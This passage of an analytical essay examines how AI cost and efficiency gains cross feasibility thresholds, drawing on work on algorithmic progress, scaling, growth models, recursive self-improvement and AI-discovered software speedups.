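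Models for a single kind of task can be far smaller. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 14 megabytes, less than many phone apps. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, so its small size reduces the resources needed to solve puzzles but doesn't expand what a home user can do more generally.

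The information a system retains between steps can matter as much as the machine's memory capacity. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it grows too long.

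| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In ARC Prize's tests, greater effort raised the model's score considerably when it kept only notes, but even at maximum effort it scored far lower than it did at low effort with its reasoning preserved. Preserving the reasoning also made the runs about 3.7 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens on games that both methods solved. The scores were higher because the model had more information at each move, not because it ran faster.

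All of these runs cost more than the $10,000 limit given in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, yet ARC Prize reports them as the best results so far. An organisation can raise its budget when somebody achieves a result worth paying for, whereas a graphics card's memory capacity is fixed.

### Many small jumps

If AI can suddenly become usable for a single task, the whole economy might also change in jumps. The best estimate of the thresholds' combined effect is for computer vision. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues asked which visual tasks in American workplaces would be cheaper to automate than to leave to people. They estimated the accuracy each task required, the cost of building and running a system that accurate, and the wages an employer would save.

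One of the paper's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. In a company with 1,000 bakers, the same system would save about $2.9 million a year and could easily pay for itself.

Svanberg and colleagues found that, of the wages paid for visual tasks that AI could technically do, only 23% were for tasks that would be cheaper to automate. That share would grow gradually as the cost of automation fell. If costs halved every year from 2023, half of the tasks would be cheaper to automate only by 2026, after an eightfold fall in cost. People would still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042, after a fall of about 500,000-fold.

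These figures come from a model of employers' choices, not from a record of what employers did. They also depend on the assumption that a company builds a separate system for each task. General-purpose AI models that can already interpret pictures avoid much of the expense of doing so. Compute is only part of the cost, so a tenfold speedup would reduce the total by much less than tenfold if most of the money went on engineers and data collection. A supplier that built one system for 200 small bakeries could cut the development cost per bakery 200-fold without any speedup.

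A spread of budgets smooths the total just as a spread of task sizes or deadlines does. Suppose 600 companies each want one task done, and each task costs $10,000 to compute. The most each company would pay ranges from one cent to $10,000, with 100 companies in each tenfold range. In a second group of 600, 540 companies have a limit of exactly $5, perhaps because a person charges that much for the task, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the same six ranges.

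| Cost of a task | Tasks done, budgets spread out | Tasks done, budgets bunched at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| $100 | 200 | 20 |
| $10 | 300 | 30 |
| $1 | 400 | 580 |
| $0.10 | 500 | 590 |
| $0.01 | 600 | 600 |

Each company goes from no result to a result in a single step. The number of companies with a result rises steadily in the first group, but in the second it jumps from about 30 to about 570 when the cost reaches $5.

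Let N(c) be the number of tasks for which somebody would pay at least c. A speedup of s lowers the cost from c to c/s and adds the N(c/s) − N(c) tasks whose budgets lie between the new cost and the old. If budgets are spread evenly over D tenfold ranges, the share of tasks added is log₁₀(s)/D. With six ranges, a threefold speedup adds 8% of the tasks and a 40-fold one adds 27%. A modest speedup visibly increases the total only if many budgets lie just below the current cost.

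A smooth rise can still be fast. Costs would pass through all six ranges in about five and a half years at Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, but would take 26 years at 1.7-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on the science questions.

Money budgets probably vary widely, as the bakeries suggest, because the same task is worth more to a larger company. Some may cluster because many employers pay similar wages for similar work. Memory budgets cluster at the memory sizes of commercial graphics cards, such as 24 GB. Some delay budgets cluster even more tightly, because they depend on human senses or a fixed playback speed. If a video plays at 16 frames a second, a model that speeds up from generating 15 frames a second to 17 becomes fast enough for all its viewers.

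## Measurements and models of AI progress

A streaming video model becomes usable at a known frame rate. AI as a whole has no known equivalent, so forecasters usually measure its progress in training compute. This works well for comparing models, but it makes feasibility thresholds hard to see.

### Counting an improvement as compute

Researchers plot some measure of capability against the compute used to train each model and get a rising line. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the line moves to the left, and the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match the model's capability.

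This way of measuring progress defines every improvement as equivalent to some amount of additional compute. It therefore assumes that more compute could have achieved the same result, and a new capability can appear only as a large amount of compute. That amount may far exceed anyone's budget, but forecasters seldom compare the two.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide figures for a worked example. They trained small language models of two designs, the transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Text is partly unpredictable, so they assumed that no model could get below 1.9 on their data. They fitted the rest of the loss with two curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

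LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C. It is C^0.388/106,000 times as much.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 90 |
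| 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 | 3,200 |

The transformer's gain grows about sixfold with every hundredfold increase in compute, so it is a scale-dependent improvement. A constant-factor speedup would give the same gain in every row.

We can compare the last row with a budget by converting it to GPU time. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might change the economy, puts Nvidia's H100 at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. At full speed, one H100 could train the transformer in four months, while the LSTM would need about a thousand of them for a year, which a large company could afford today. But an LSTM must process each text in order, so its training is harder to divide among GPUs, and the FLOP count doesn't include the resulting delay.

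The LSTM figures are also extrapolations. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the last row extrapolates by more than eight orders of magnitude.

### When no amount of compute is enough

Suppose a model answers questions about long reports but can read only the last 2,000 tokens. One question in five depends on an earlier page, and the model can't guess the answers to those questions. Its error rate is 20% + 30%/√C, where C is training compute in units of the smallest run. The error rate falls from 50% after one unit to 21% after 900 units and 20.1% after 90,000, but it never reaches 20%.

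Suppose a new model with a longer context trains for one unit. If it gets 21% of the questions wrong, its compute-equivalent gain is 900. If it gets 20.1% wrong, the gain is 90,000, although few users would notice the difference. If it gets 19% wrong, the gain is undefined, because the old method can't reach that error rate with any amount of training. Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition likewise gives no value where the older method has levelled off.

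Even the weak form of the more-compute reply is false for that last result. The developer could have spent the money on extending the old model's context, but that would have changed the method, and the longer inputs might not have fit in memory.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

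They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested, including better data, raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

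Next they trained each design at a range of sizes. Removing the refinements made since 2017 hardly changed the slope of the transformer's curve, but the LSTM's curve was clearly flatter. By extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, they accounted for most of the missing efficiency.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
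| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two largest changes both depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The total is uncertain, and could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger. Better tuning of LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale them up. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than any of the individual numbers.

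Because the gain depends on scale, the apparent rate of progress depends on what a researcher compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that differ only in size and use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year as developers spend more on compute, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A forecaster who compares them with LSTMs could therefore report rapid progress in methods during years when nobody invented a new method.

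Their measure counts only FLOP, so it also misses constant-factor speedups like FlashAttention's.

### Why a cheap test can miss a large gain

Rebalancing model size and data is one change that looks worthless in a small experiment. With a given amount of training compute, developers can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and used this rule to train the Chinchilla model.

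With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the OpenAI rule gives a model with about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens, while the DeepMind rule gives one with about 6 billion weights trained on 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching from the OpenAI rule to the DeepMind rule. The gain is 1% at 10^19 FLOP, which a laboratory could easily mistake for chance variation, 22% at 10^20 FLOP, and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A test at 10^19 FLOP would use less than a thousandth of the large run's compute, but its result would give the laboratory no reason to fund the large run.

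This strengthens the argument that a rich buyer may not know which computation to buy. Small trials can also overstate how well an innovation will work at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### Shifting a line or changing its slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability score. They related this score to training compute F as follows:

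capability = k · ln F + b

Raising b shifts the line up, so the compute needed for any given capability falls by the same factor at every scale. Their estimates are k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Raising k makes the line steeper, so the factor depends on scale. If k rose by a tenth while b stayed the same, the old method would need F^1.1 FLOP to match a model trained with F FLOP using the new method. The new method would therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of 126 at F = 10^21 and 316 at F = 10^25.

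Ho and colleagues had too little data to tell whether k had changed, so they assumed it hadn't. Their estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, which imply annual progress of anywhere from almost nothing to 50-fold. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho attributes much of this decline to better data.

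The same framework shows how far the choice of test can exaggerate or hide a gain in efficiency. A model with capability C gets a score of

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where D is the difficulty of the test and α is larger when its tasks are close together in difficulty. By the equation for k, a tenfold gain in training efficiency raises capability by 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39. That is about the distance between o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024, and GPT-5.

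If a test's difficulty D lies in the middle of that interval, the score rises from 45% to 55% when α is 1, but from 13% to 87% when α is 10. If D is a full unit above the starting capability, the score with α = 10 rises from 0.005% to about 0.2%, and both scores would appear as zero on almost any ordinary test.

### Improvements that resist a number

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the improvements in language models since 2018 into five kinds:

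- Changes to the learning method itself. Apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between size and data, Byrnes thinks these add up to less than a factor of ten.
- Methods that make long contexts practical.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention.
- Better training data, including text written by larger models.
- Additions that are hard to describe as efficiency, such as training models to reason or to handle pictures.

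The long-context methods matter most for the feasibility argument. A 2019 method reduced the memory needed for long texts but lowered quality somewhat, and later methods recovered most of that quality. Byrnes calls these advances very important but can't find a figure for them. Scores on short texts wouldn't reflect their main benefit, and the old method may be too impractical to run on long texts to provide a comparison.

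Optimisations are easier to measure, but their gains are limited. A program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, and it can't store a number in less than one bit. According to a list compiled by a reader of the essay, one large training run in 2019 used 30% of its chips' peak speed, one in 2022 used 46%, and several in 2024 and 2025 used 38% to 55%. A program that uses 40% can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips unless it also does less arithmetic. Byrnes thinks optimisation could speed up a careless first version about 20-fold but can't keep delivering tenfold gains every two years.

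Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much higher estimate in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", usually of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He guessed that such advances, including more efficient use of hardware, were then raising efficiency about fourfold a year.

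Byrnes objects that a fourfold improvement every year for seven years would be a factor of about 16,000, which seems far too much for designs that have changed so little. Double counting may partly explain the high figure. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. Engineers who restore it to 60% achieve a 1.5-fold improvement, but they only recover what the expansion lost. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain overstates the total improvement.

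Amodei's wording allows a smaller total, since he gives fourfold as the current rate and cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. Five years at 1.68 and two at 4 would give only about 210. Byrnes considers that reading too generous, because a few tenfold multipliers would already exceed that total. Amodei has seen far more evidence from inside a laboratory than Byrnes, who acknowledges he has no experience training language models, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

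Byrnes tests the lower estimates on nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction breaks down roughly into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. A hobbyist can now afford to train a model of this standard from scratch. The strong form of the more-compute reply holds for the model itself, since OpenAI paid to train one of this standard in 2019.

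### A tenfold improvement in a growth model

Growth models link improvements in AI to further improvements or to the wider economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the conventional equation for capability:

C = A · T

Here T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training method. Cunningham and colleagues think that the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues rules this equation out, and they offer an extreme alternative in which better methods help only when there is enough compute to exploit them:

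C = min(A, T) · T

Neither equation includes a threshold, but we can add one. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so C is 100 in either model, and a useful task requires a capability of 500.

| | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After A rises tenfold | 1,000 | 100 |
| After T then triples | 3,000 | 900 |

The better method makes the task possible immediately under the conventional equation. Under the alternative, it has no effect at first, and the task becomes possible only once compute has grown 2.24-fold. Without the better method, compute must grow fivefold in both models. If the next useful task requires a capability of 5,000, the tenfold improvement makes no new task possible in either model, even where measured capability rises tenfold.

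The alternative equation may be too pessimistic about what laboratories could do with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If they couldn't get more compute, they might look for methods that work better in small runs.

Both equations are about training. If engineers make a finished model ten times faster to run, as the shipping company's did, A, T and C all stay the same. *GATE* does include the effect of running a model for longer. If a model trained with effective compute C_T can use ι times as much compute while running, its reach is

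C_T · ι^(1/m)

with m between 1 and 2. A tenfold cut in running costs lets a user with a fixed budget raise ι tenfold, which is worth a training run 3.2 to 10 times as large. The model can then do whatever tasks lie within the added range. If there are none, the user gets ten times as much of the same work for the money. The substitution also has a limit. Beyond a few powers of ten, extra running time can't make up for too little training, so *GATE* accepts the more-compute reply only within that range.

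In *GATE*, a single quantity, effective compute, determines which tasks AI can do. The paper warns that this treats two kinds of progress as one. A technique that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks does "not necessarily widen the overall range of automatable work", whereas a new design may make new tasks possible without much reducing the compute needed for old ones. Some steps also have to run in order, however much hardware is available. The paper concludes that the thresholds for automation could come earlier or later than the model predicts.

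Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens when AI systems improve their own software. The result depends on the return to research, r, which is defined so that doubling all the research done so far makes software 2^r times as efficient. If AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to the efficiency of their software, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1 and more time when r is below 1.

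| Return r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If the AI researchers become ten times faster, every figure in the table falls to a tenth of its value, but progress still slows down in the top row and speeds up in the bottom one. The speedup matters more when it is enough to cross a feasibility threshold. If AI researchers cost four times as much as people for the same work, no laboratory uses them and the feedback never starts. A tenfold speedup makes them cheaper than people and starts the feedback, and r then determines how far it goes.

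Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho points out that they are based on software progress of threefold a year and would be higher if the rate were tenfold. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less than the estimates imply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependence could support arguments for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

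Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in their productivity after the company's models had gained about 16 points. Even at face value, that is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They also expect temporary spurts when AI speeds up one part of the research and another part then becomes the bottleneck.

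### Speedups that AI systems have found

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. The table compares its results with the factoring program that Eric Lu developed with Devin agents in 2026.

| What became faster | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Training of Google's Gemini models | 1.01 |
| One matrix program used in that training | 1.23 |
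| A FlashAttention program | up to 1.33 |
| Sieving for the factors of RSA-260 | about 10 |

AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but are far smaller than the speedups in the case histories. ENIAC's forecasts needed a twofold speedup to be useful, streaming video needed one of about 22-fold, and the graphics card that trained the record digit-reading network was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

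One reason for the difference is that experts had already tuned Google's programs. Another is Amdahl's law. A 23% speedup of one program cut the whole training time by only 1%, so that program must have taken up about 5% of the time, and making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

A small speedup can be enough when a system is close to a threshold. The video model CausVid needed only 28% more speed for continuous playback. Making its attention step 1.33 times as fast would have been enough if attention took up nearly nine-tenths of the running time. Small gains also multiply, so about 24 successive speedups of 10% each make a program ten times as fast.

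AI agents don't yet seem able to keep finding such gains by spending more. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human work. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars.

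If each 1% speedup kept costing $2,500, a tenfold speedup would take about 231 steps and cost about $580,000, and the price would probably rise as people used up the easy ideas. Once the agents' progress had stopped, more compute could not replace people. Making the agents ten times cheaper would mostly have let METR reach the same plateau for a few hundred dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so it is uncertain where the plateau lies.

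The tenfold saving in factoring is closer to the size needed to make an impractical computation feasible. Lu's agents were adapting an existing program to GPUs, which left much more room for improvement than Google's tuned code did. They also worked with an engineer who had chosen the goal and the algorithm, so the result doesn't show what agents can find alone.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it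 could help other developers move faster.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Their condition requires progress to keep accelerating while staff and compute stay fixed. A doubled pace is compatible with this result, because AI assistance could double the pace once and then add little more.

We also can't infer from METR's estimate how many feasibility thresholds Anthropic's models have crossed or will cross soon. It is a rate of improvement, which could come from faster programs, better data or new training methods, and only faster programs speed up the same computation. It also doesn't account for potential users' budgets. At double the earlier pace, a task that would have become affordable in eight months might now take four. If the next task that anyone wants was ten years away, it would still take five years, and nobody could use the models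 for it until then, even as they improved.
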